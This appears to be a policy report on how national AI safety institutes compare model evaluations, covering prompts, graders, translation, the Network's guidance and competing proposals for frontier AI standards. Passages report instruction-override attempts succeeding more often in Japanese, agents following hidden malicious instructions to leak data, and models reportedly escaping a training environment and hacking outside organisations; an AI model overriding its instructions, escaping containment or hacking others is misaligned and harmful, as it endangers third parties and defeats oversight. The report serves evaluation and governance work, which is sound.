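The exercises compared fewer institutes than took part in them. According to Adan and colleagues' record of what each member did, the institutes that led each exercise also ran its main tests. In the second exercise, for example, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while most other members translated prompts and checked answers. The published reports do not mention Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise. The clearest comparison of several institutes' own scores is still the small pilot of November 2024.

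### Prompts, settings and tools

One of the pilot's tests was GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Singapore's first score was 89.9 per cent and the American score was 96.4, although both teams had put the same eight worked examples in the prompt. The three institutes exchanged their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), they traced the gap to their software, which extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on how much the model could write. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent, close to the American score and slightly above Britain's 94.8.

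The reading test, SQuAD2.0, includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether a model will make something up. On this test, the scores differed because the teams prompted the model differently. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The American team wrote more prescriptive instructions, told the model to reason step by step and spent longer improving the prompt, and the model scored 82.7. The British and American margins of error were each less than half a point, so chance cannot explain the gap between those two scores.

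These scores are all valid, but they measure different things. The American score is the best estimate of what the model could do with help, while the British score is closer to what a user with a simple prompt would get. A government worried about skilled attackers would need the American score. But the American team changed several things at once, so the pilot does not show which change affected the score most.

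The third exercise tested such changes more systematically. British, Australian and EU testers gave two open-weight models 119 capture-the-flag hacking challenges from two public sets, Cybench and Intercode. They first agreed on a standard set-up of ten attempts per challenge, up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, and tools for typing commands and running Python programs. They then changed one part of the set-up at a time. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these changes made less difference than the testers had expected. The choice of challenge set mattered most, because Cybench was much harder than Intercode for both models.

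Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, clearly affected only one of the models. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15 on Intercode, Model E tried more than twice as many distinct actions, but its average score fell by about 39 per cent. Model F's score hardly changed, probably because other settings already limited how unusual its output could be. (The report's closing summary swaps the two models, but its detailed results consistently show that E was the sensitive one.) Two institutes that used different temperatures could therefore get similar scores for F but very different scores for E.

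Removing a tool affected the models' success less than their token use. When the testers removed the Python tool, the models often ran Python through the command line instead. On Intercode, this multiplied Model E's token use by 13 and Model F's by 120. An institute with a generous token limit might therefore see little change in its results when a tool is missing, while one with a tight limit might conclude that the model could not do the task.

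Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped Model E. It had reached the limit in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, but mostly because it was repeating itself. Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit could hide the abilities of stronger models, so each institute would need to recheck the limit for each new generation of models.

These findings come from only two models, and the margins of error were wide. When the testers found no significant effect from a new prompt or a missing tool, the effect may have been too small to detect.

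### Attempts and broken tasks

On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 challenges in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did the same on 39. On such challenges, the score depends heavily on how the institute combines the attempts. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a challenge each time. An institute that reports the average of ten attempts would give it about 30 per cent. An institute that counts the challenge as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds would have about a 97 per cent chance of giving it full marks. The average suits a company that wants to know how reliable a product is, while success in any attempt is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

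More attempts also make a score more stable, but in the agent tests the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Further attempts measure a model's performance on the same challenges more precisely, but they do not make a small set of challenges more representative.

Some failures had little to do with the model. One Intercode prompt gave the wrong name for the file the model had to open, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another challenge, both models failed all ten times after the test computer could not download a file that a web browser could reach. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 per cent of Model E's failures and 40 per cent of Model F's. A stronger model could have worked around many of these faults, but they probably made the scores too low. If one institute repaired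 such faults and another did not, their scores would differ even with identical prompts.

The model itself may also differ. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and companies that host an open-weight model may run it in different ways. Some use quantisation, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory and can make it less capable. In the second exercise, Japan and Australia repeated some of Singapore's tests on their own systems to see whether the computing environment affected the results.

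### Graders

Institutes often use another language model to mark answers, because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of them. In the second exercise, Singapore's testers sent the two models requests involving crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to override the model's instructions. An automated grader judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people checked its judgements. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the grader disagreed with people on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 per cent, followed by Telugu, at 15 per cent.

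The Japanese institute's figures show how such errors distort a comparison. On one set of 400 requests, people judged 81 of the first model's answers unacceptable, and the grader caught only 41 of them. People judged 30 of the second model's answers unacceptable, and the grader caught 11. An institute that relied on the grader would therefore have reported that about 90 per cent of the first model's answers were acceptable instead of about 80, and 97 per cent of the second model's instead of 92.5. Because the grader's error was about twice as large for the first model, an institute could not correct the scores by subtracting the same amount from both.

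Disagreements were most often about answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. The grader often took the warning at face value.

Grading agents was harder still. In the third exercise, Singapore's testers gave two models simulated tools, such as email and banking software, and used 156 tasks in each language to check whether the models would commit fraud or leak private information. Human graders disagreed with one of the two automated graders in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and with the other in 23 to 41 per cent. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the human graders failed it for starting, but an automated grader sometimes passed it because it had not finished.

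Human reviewers are not a perfect reference either. Korean reviewers in the second exercise sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. French and English reviewers reached different verdicts on answers with similar content because they disagreed about how much detail made an answer useful to a criminal. In the report on the third exercise, one model's English score is given as 57.1 per cent in Canada's chapter and 60 per cent in France's, with no explanation of the difference.

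### Languages

Most public tests are in English, so testers elsewhere have to translate them, which can change a question's difficulty or even its purpose. In the second exercise, one English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds innocent. A model that agreed to help in Malay was therefore not answering the same request. Local law can also change what a question tests. Canada's testers, who assessed Cantonese answers under Canadian law, found that a request for a pirated copy of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for piracy, because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired.

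Agents add a problem because testers must translate the tools as well as the task. If a translator changes a person's name in the task but not in the simulated address book, the agent can't find the person and the test records a technical failure. Adapting the content can make tasks more realistic, but the versions are then no longer identical. For example, when Singapore's team put Kenya's fraud tasks into Hindi, it replaced the Kenyan mobile payment service M-Pesa with an Indian one.

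Translation problems do not explain all the differences between languages. In the second exercise, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other 73.7 per cent, and every language was within about 10 to 15 points of English. The gap was larger in Japan's own tests, where attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. A government that read only the English result would have underestimated the risk to Japanese users.

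In the agent tests, the same result could mean different things in different languages. The weaker of the two agents leaked sensitive information less often in Farsi than in English. After reading the transcripts, Canada's testers attributed this not to better protection but to the agent being worse at following the hidden malicious instructions in Farsi and at using the translated tools. The testers expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

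Newer evidence suggests that better models have not solved the language problem. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot et al., 2026), a study from Meta, tested seven agents on everyday tasks in ten languages other than English. With three attempts at each task, the agents scored between 8.8 and 18.4 points lower than in English, and larger models did not close the gap. Most of the test material was machine-translated and experts checked only part of it, so translation errors may explain some of the gap.

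### What the Network recommends

Members learned from the exercises to agree on methods before a test instead of reconciling their results afterwards. In the cyber part of the second exercise, they settled the prompts and software at the start, which saved time and made the results easier to compare, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

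The Network finished its first guidance around the time of its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) reports that the guidance was published there on 24 July. It is for outside testers who assess models for governments and businesses, and it covers tests that software marks automatically. It builds on draft guidance from NIST, so the American approach strongly influences it.

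*Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that testers always mark answers with the same criteria and the same grader. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. Testers comparing two prompts should keep everything else the same, but those who want to know the most a model can do may need a different prompt for each model, because a prompt that suits one may limit another.

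Testers should also avoid improving their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. Otherwise they may find a prompt that happens to suit those questions and overestimate the model. The guidance suggests dividing a test into three parts: two to five questions for first experiments, about 70 to 80 per cent of the rest for improving the set-up, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. This makes the score fairer but less precise. If a model solves 60 per cent of 100 questions, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is about 5 points. With only 25 questions left for the final score, it is almost 10. The Network says that the proportions are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in each part matters more.

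Other recommendations deal directly with problems from the exercises:

- **Attempts.** Run each question several times, and report how the attempts were combined into a score.
- **Model.** Record the version, the company hosting it, the amount of reasoning allowed and whether safeguards were on. Compare early results with published scores to catch a badly configured copy.
- **Grading.** Check an automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample.
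- **Transcripts.** Look for misunderstood instructions, refusals, signs that the model knows it is in a test, and cheating, such as looking up the answers online.
- **Records.** Keep complete logs of what the model and the grader received and wrote, along with the settings and the exact version of the code.
- **Uncertainty.** Report standard errors or a similar measure with every score.

Two institutes could follow all of this advice and still report different scores, because it lets testers choose the number of attempts, the prompt and the amount of reasoning. Its main benefit is that each institute would have the records to explain the difference. In the pilot, the three institutes used that kind of information to find their software problems.

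The guidance leaves out several kinds of test that matter most for national security. It does not cover attempts to get round safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, or the special problems of testing agents. Nor does it explain how to interpret results or design new tests. The members began with the kind of evaluation a new tester is likely to run first, and they plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). UK AISI also considers it an open question how to test whole AI systems, such as a model combined with a company's own software and data. The guidance is not a formal standard, though a standards body could draw on it.

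### Why totals are not enough

Suppose institutes A and B each run the same 100 tasks once on the same model. The model solves 62 tasks in A's set-up and 54 in B's. Officials who see only these totals need to know whether the eight-point gap comes from differences between the set-ups or from chance.

One way to judge is to treat the two scores as separate samples. The variance of a score is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. The variances of two separate samples add up, so the standard error of the gap is:

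√(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.54 × 0.46/100) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points.

The gap is only slightly larger than one standard error. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −6 to +22 points, so the officials could not rule out that the gap was due to chance.

But this method assumes that each institute drew its own 100 tasks and that one of them might have got an easier set. In fact, they used the same tasks. If the institutes exchange their results task by task, the officials can see where the two set-ups disagreed:

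| | B solved | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| **A solved** | 52 | 10 |
| **A failed** | 2 | 36 |

The set-ups had the same result on 88 tasks, which therefore say nothing about which is better. To compare them, score each task +1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.08, the same eight-point gap. The variance of these scores is 0.12 − 0.08², or 0.1136, so the standard error is:

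√(0.1136/100) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 points.

The gap is now about 2.4 standard errors, and the 95 per cent range runs from about 1 to 15 points. A simpler check gives a similar answer. If the set-ups were equally good, each of the 12 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur only about 4 per cent of the time. A's set-up therefore probably gets more out of the model.

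Nobody could work this out from the totals alone, because scores of 62 and 54 could also mean that A alone solved 30 tasks and B alone solved 22. The standard error would then be about 7 points again, and the gap could easily be chance. Many disagreements in both directions would also be a warning, since they could mean that the results vary a lot from one run to the next or that each set-up suits different tasks.

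Institutes therefore need to share item-level results, meaning the outcome of every task, not just totals. If they ran each task ten times, they should share how many of those runs succeeded. These figures would also show which tasks to investigate first. In the example, the testers could start with the logs of the 12 tasks on which they disagreed instead of reading all 200. They might find that B's software had cut off long answers, as happened in the pilot, or that a file was missing from B's test computer.

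Item-level results are also safer to share than transcripts, because they can be just a list of task codes and outcomes. UK AISI says it favours openness about a test's purpose and method, with "selective disclosure" of sensitive material such as chemical and biological questions or ways to get round safeguards. Canada's institute supports a similar balance in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian industry ministry (ISED), which argues that evaluators should give enough information for others to understand and trust their results.

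Codes help only if both institutes have the same tasks. In most US-UK tests in 2024, each institute used its own tasks, so even exchanging all their item-level results would not have allowed this kind of comparison. To make it possible, institutes would have to share at least some secret tasks and trust each other not to leak them.

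## What would a common safety standard contain, and who would write it?

Even if every institute ran its tests the same way, governments would still have to decide what developers must do with the results. People use "safety standard" to mean three things. A measurement standard is an agreed way to run and report a test. A process standard tells a developer how to manage risk. A risk threshold is a level of capability or danger at which the developer must act, for example by adding safeguards or delaying release. Governments have made the most progress on measurement. They share some general principles on process but have no common threshold.

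### Measurement, process and thresholds

Suppose a model may be able to attack company networks. A measurement standard would fix how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use and how testers report the score. A process standard would require the developer to run the test before release, have outsiders check it and keep records. A threshold might require stronger safeguards before the model goes on sale if it can complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A developer could follow the first two standards and still release a dangerous model, because neither sets a score that is too high.

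The Network's July 2026 guidance on automated tests is the nearest thing to a common measurement standard. A group that includes the US, the UK and the EU backs it, but it is not a formal standard.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, contains the most detailed process standard backed by a public authority. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write down how they will identify and reduce severe risks, to use independent evaluators in most cases, and to report on each model to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the AI Act. All the G7 governments accepted similar principles in their 2023 code of conduct, but they disagree about whether the law should require any of these practices.

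The working examples of thresholds come from companies. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for cyber capability. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards at that level, during development as well as before release. Another company could set its thresholds differently. Even the EU code leaves signatories to define their own levels of risk and explain why they consider them acceptable.

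In Seoul in May 2024, more than two dozen governments, including the US and the UK, agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. Two years later, the G7's digital ministers were still only promising to discuss how to make risk assessments comparable. Thresholds are harder to agree on than methods because governments must judge how much danger to accept in return for a useful product, and because a strict threshold could keep a country's own companies off the market.

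*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards. The proposal bases these levels on the US categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. The agencies would have six months to publish levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. That deadline looks optimistic, since they would need reliable tests to sort AI models into levels.

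### Who is writing the texts

Several organisations are working on parts of a common standard, but most of them are not working on frontier risks.

ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, run a joint committee on AI called SC 42, whose members include China as well as the G7 countries. Its best-known product, ISO/IEC 42001, is a process standard for any organisation that makes or uses AI. An auditor can use it to certify that a company has a system for managing risk, but the certificate does not show what the company's models can do.

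ETSI, a European standards body, has turned a British code of practice on AI cybersecurity into a European standard. It covers protecting AI systems from attacks, such as tampering with their training data, rather than attacks that a model might carry out. Two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards for "high-risk" uses under the EU's AI Act, such as software that screens job applicants. These standards are behind schedule and mostly cover products built with AI rather than frontier models themselves. Britain's national standards body still belongs to CEN and CENELEC, so British experts can help write the standards even though Britain has left the EU.

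In the US, NIST writes voluntary guidance on measurement, including the draft guide to uplift, and CAISI supplies much of the technical knowledge. Developers take part in many of these bodies at once. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists SC 42 and a NIST-led consortium among the company's commitments, and describes Appia, an effort to make safety practices compatible across companies and jurisdictions. A government that wants to influence these texts therefore needs technical staff with time to attend many meetings.

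In the US, the texts closest to a frontier safety standard come from President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order requires agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to decide the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The government would set this threshold, but so far it covers only cyber risk. The order also rules out a mandatory licence.

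In early July the administration was negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who gets access to new models in the US and abroad. An announcement seemed possible within a week. Instead, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House said at the start of August that its framework was complete but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. By early September officials were reviewing Astra under the voluntary system, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the review a "productive process".

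Some secrecy is reasonable for cyber tests, but allies can't adopt a threshold they haven't seen. The US could share the threshold with Britain and Canada through intelligence channels, but that would exclude most of the G7.

### Testing before release in three jurisdictions

The requirement to test a model before release shows how far apart the US, the UK and the EU still are.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
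|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law require developers to test? | No federal requirement | No | Yes, for the most capable general-purpose models |
| Who tests before release? | CAISI and other agencies, if the developer agrees | AISI, if the developer agrees | The developer, usually with independent evaluators if it has signed the code |
| What does the public authority receive? | Access for up to 30 days | Whatever access the developer allows | A report on the model and its risks |
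| Can the authority stop a release? | Not under the June order, though the government has used export controls | AISI cannot | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk |

The EU imposes the strongest legal duties on developers. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. The Act refers to "standardised protocols" for these evaluations, but few exist for the most dangerous capabilities. These duties apply even to developers that don't sign the EU's voluntary code of practice. As passed in 2024, the Act lets the Commission fine developers from August 2026, by up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

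The US and the UK have more experienced government testers but depend on developers' consent. None of the three jurisdictions requires a developer to give a frontier model to government testers and wait for the results before releasing it. Some American states have gone further than the federal government on disclosure. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that Anthropic supported because they make developers more open about their safety procedures and incidents.

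All three systems could still use the same test. If a developer let AISI and CAISI test a model together, the developer could include their findings in its report to the EU's AI Office. But the three authorities might draw different conclusions from the same result because they have no common threshold.

### What the executives proposed at Evian

At a working lunch on the last day of the Evian summit, 17 June 2026, heads of AI companies asked the G7 leaders for common standards. Altman, the first of them to speak, suggested an international forum. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) quotes Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, as saying that countries and businesses in the room were "coalescing" around a forum in which democracies would try to set standards. He hoped the standards would also lead to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier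 models".

That link to access mattered because the US had cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 five days earlier. A government that had helped set the standards and met them would have a stronger case for access to the models. It would also have a reason to accept standards it disliked.

Two unnamed people cited by CNBC said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the lunch produced no binding commitment. Lehane described a growing consensus, but his company was promoting the idea, and the leaders did not adopt it in their published texts.

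### The plans of Amodei, Altman and Hassabis

By mid-July all three executives had published plans. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that they agree on many points. All three want outsiders to examine frontier models before release, rules to cover only the few models that could do catastrophic harm, and the US to lead internationally. They disagree about what the US government should control.

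Amodei wants a system like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for the government or for private organisations that it authorises and inspects. In either case the government could block or reverse a release.

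Anthropic's proposed rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act, but only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic published the proposal on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's export order. Amodei had asked for a power limited to the four risks and protected against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and the export order had no such published limits.

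SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Altman, in a Financial Times article on 1 July, proposed an international forum that would set standards, analyse risks impartially and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". He modelled it partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The forum would include government representatives and independent experts, and would also help keep AI companies from racing each other unsafely.

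OpenAI's plan for the US itself is more modest. OpenAI argues in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the federal government should lead testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI. But its proposed evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which contrasts this with Anthropic's plan. The institute adds that policymakers would still have to create most of what OpenAI's system needs, including threshold definitions and organisations able to assess models.

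*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Hassabis, proposes something closer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American brokers and is overseen by a federal agency. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the US. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones of its own, so that developers could not train for them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

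| | Amodei | Altman | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model for the new system | Aviation regulator | Nuclear agency, among others | Self-regulator for brokers |
| Washington's role | Authorises testers and can block releases | Leads an international forum | Oversees a body that industry mostly pays for |
| How it would enforce the rules | Law from the start | Access to models for those who follow the rules | Voluntary, then a condition of sale in the US |
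| Role for other countries | Coalition of democracies with compatible rules | Members of the forum | Could build international standards on the American ones |

The plans also differ on how to pick the models that need testing. Training computation is easy to count but a rough guide to danger, because a small model can be better at hacking than a large one. Hassabis would use scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks, which are closer to what governments care about but depend on good measurement. His plan would also cover models from any country, whether or not the developer published the weights.

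The plans would give Britain or Japan different amounts of influence. Amodei would let each member of the coalition keep full authority over its own affairs and have regulators learn from each other. Hassabis hopes for an international consensus later but reserves no seats on the American body for foreign governments. Altman's forum would give allies a seat from the start, but they would find it hard to object to decisions because the US would lead the forum and reward members with access to American models.

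### Would the largest companies write rules that suit them?

Brookings, a Washington think tank, replied to the Evian proposals on 1 July in *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). The paper advises the G7 to accept the idea of common standards with two changes. Governments and civil society must help write them, and countries must be able to enforce them. It points to the international rules on money laundering, where a country that fails to comply can end up on a financial blacklist, and to the Basel III rules on bank capital, which national regulators enforce.

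Brookings also wants the standards to cover competition, including whether smaller developers can get computing power and connect their products to the largest models. This would make the standards more useful to the public but harder to agree on, since governments that all fear cyberattacks may disagree about regulating American technology companies. The case for enforcement is stronger, because developers can easily opt out of a voluntary system, as Anthropic did when it skipped AISI's test of Mythos 5.1.

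The worry about who writes the rules is partly about the cost of complying with them. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with them, so Gomez has a commercial interest too.

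The published plans partly address critics' concerns about cost. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, and Anthropic's revenue and spending limits would exempt most start-ups. The plans do less to address concerns about control. If the leading companies choose the benchmarks, they can decide when a rival counts as a frontier developer and which dangers it has to test for. For example, they might require safeguards that work only when a company runs the model on its own servers, which an open-weight developer could not provide.

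Funding raises a similar problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, co-written by former National Security Agency and NIST officials, compares a body funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the firms they rated. It suggests using only non-industry money to define "safe" and "tested", while letting companies pay for shared testing equipment. It also predicts that the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan would be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body set international standards. That seems right, especially after the restrictions of 2026.

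In July the White House was reviewing a proposal for a body like the one Hassabis described. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was involved in developing it. 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, citing The Information, that the proposal stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly objected. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

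The three companies took up the invitation. In September they were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and approve auditors. The companies had not decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. They did not expect Meta or most open-model developers to be in the first round of assessments.

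This body could produce a usable process standard sooner than the G7, because only three companies need to agree at the start. But as planned, it would meet neither of Brookings' conditions, because governments would have no formal part in running it and a company that disliked a rule could leave.

### How mutual recognition would work

Countries can cooperate without a single set of rules. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the test. The US and the EU have a similar arrangement for medicines. In 2017 they agreed to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. American officials then assessed each EU country's inspectors, and completed the assessments for human medicines in 2019.

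For AI models, Britain and the US might proceed like this:

1. They agree on the test, including the tasks, the number of attempts, the elicitation and the way to report a score.
2. AISI and CAISI both run it on the same version of the same model. They compare the results task by task until they can explain the differences.
3. Each country checks that the other's testers have the skills, secure systems and independence from developers that the work requires.
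4. When a new model arrives, one institute tests it and sends a full report to the other.
5. The second country accepts the results, compares them with its own threshold and decides what the developer must do there.
6. Either country can audit the other's work, repeat a test that looks wrong or suspend the arrangement.

The fifth step lets the US and Britain disagree about risk. Britain could accept an American score and still demand stronger safeguards than the US does. But the score has to mean the same thing in both countries, which is why the first two steps come before the rest.

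Suppose both countries require extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 60 of 100 hacking tasks. As in the earlier example, a model solves 62 in one institute's set-up and 54 in the other's. If the countries recognise each other's results, the developer can take its model to the second institute and avoid the extra safeguards in both countries. The less thorough institute would in effect set the standard for everyone, and institutes that wanted developers' cooperation would have a reason to test less thoroughly.

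Governments are still early in this process. The Network's guidance covers part of the first step for simple automated tests, and its small 2024 pilot is the best public example of the second. The interoperable standards that Britain and Canada promised in October 2026 concern security practices, which are easier to recognise than test results. Cyber tests look like the best place to start, because institutes can already run the same public challenges. Biology would be harder to start with while AISI keeps its question sets private.

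A recognised result would also need an expiry date, because developers change models after release. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a one-time certificate does not work for a system that keeps changing. The two countries would have to agree on how large an update must be to require a new test, and on whether to review old results when elicitation methods improve.

Mutual recognition of test results would save developers and small institutes time, but it would remove the second test, which was useful with o1 in 2024. Governments could accept each other's results for routine updates and keep testing the most capable new models twice.

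## Why include more countries, and why not?

If the US and Britain recognised each other's results, most of the world would still depend on tests it had no part in. Other countries can take part in different ways, from downloading free test software to receiving an unreleased model without safeguards. Few of the arguments for or against including more countries apply equally to both, though people usually argue as if a country were either in or out of a testing group.

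### Harm in countries that did no testing

One argument for including more countries is that those that bear part of a model's risk should know what its testers found. A developer can launch a model in most of the world on the same day, so a dangerous flaw can reach countries whose governments never examined the model.

Governments have publicly accepted that the risks cross borders. The Paris Call (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) describes them as "inherently global" and says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of them alone. There is also recent evidence that models can harm outsiders. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic later found that its models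 had compromised three other organisations the same month. Such incidents can happen before a model goes on sale.

But a country at risk may need a warning and a fix more than it needs to take part in the testing. If AISI finds a flaw in common banking software and the manufacturer fixes it, banks in Nairobi are safer whether or not Kenya saw the test. The risk to such countries is therefore a stronger reason to warn everyone affected promptly than to widen membership.

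### Countries that cannot test for themselves

Most governments could not replace an ally's tests with their own, because they lack the staff, the computers and the developers' cooperation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's finding that the US has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. These figures overstate the problem, since testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. A more direct comparison, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), finds that high-income countries are better prepared overall to govern frontier AI, and that technical safety and evaluation are among the weaker areas.

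This lack of capacity is also an argument against inclusion. A government without testers has few results to offer in return and may misread the ones it receives, for example by taking a low score as reassurance when the testing failed to draw out the model's full capabilities.

Lara Thurnherr of King's College London replies that sharing can build capacity. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that new institutes with early access to methods, software and research plans would duplicate less work and contribute sooner. The Network accepted this in principle when it began. In its mission statement, published in the European Commission's *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, it promises to share information and tools with regions "at all stages of development". Thurnherr concedes that preparing material for others takes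 time and money, which matters for CAISI because its budget is small.

### What testers elsewhere would notice

The Network's exercises are good evidence that English-language tests miss some failures. In Japan's tests, for example, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded more than twice as often in Japanese as in English. Everyday use can be even harder to test. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes developers in poorer countries who rely on safety filters designed in English, while their users mix languages such as Hindi and English. An attacker can also translate a request into whichever language the filters handle worst, so a weakness in Hindi also matters in English-speaking countries.

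Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, expect global cooperation to be especially useful for multilingual tests, because no single country has all the necessary knowledge of languages and cultures. But AISI could get some of that knowledge by hiring speakers of the relevant languages or paying a research group in Delhi. The need for this knowledge is therefore a strong reason to involve people from more countries but a weaker reason to include their governments, unless the test needs official information, such as police records of new kinds of fraud.

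### Repeated tests and lax jurisdictions

Developers might benefit from a wider group if it spared them a separate test in every country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies will not want to arrange access in many different ways or repeat tests that produce the same evidence. Thurnherr makes a similar point about conflicting national demands.

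This argument holds only if national tests multiply and a common one replaces them. Neither has happened yet, and government tests in the US and Britain are still voluntary. Until institutes recognise each other's results, each new member could add another request for access. Thurnherr also warns of a research "monoculture", in which everyone depends on the same methods and repeats the same mistakes. This is why it was useful that AISI used different cyber tasks in the o1 test.

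A related worry is that developers will move to wherever standards are weakest. Thurnherr argues that shared standards would reduce the risk of this "race to the bottom". The paper gives no example of a frontier developer that has moved to find weaker standards, and moving would be hard for a company that depends on American data centres and staff. A country that hoped to attract developers with weak rules would also have little reason to join.

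Users can switch models more easily than developers can relocate. In a July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants said that several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable. Common safety tests alone would not bring these firms back, because they were leaving over access and price. Stricter tests could drive more firms away if they delayed or restricted American models.

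### Whose standards are they?

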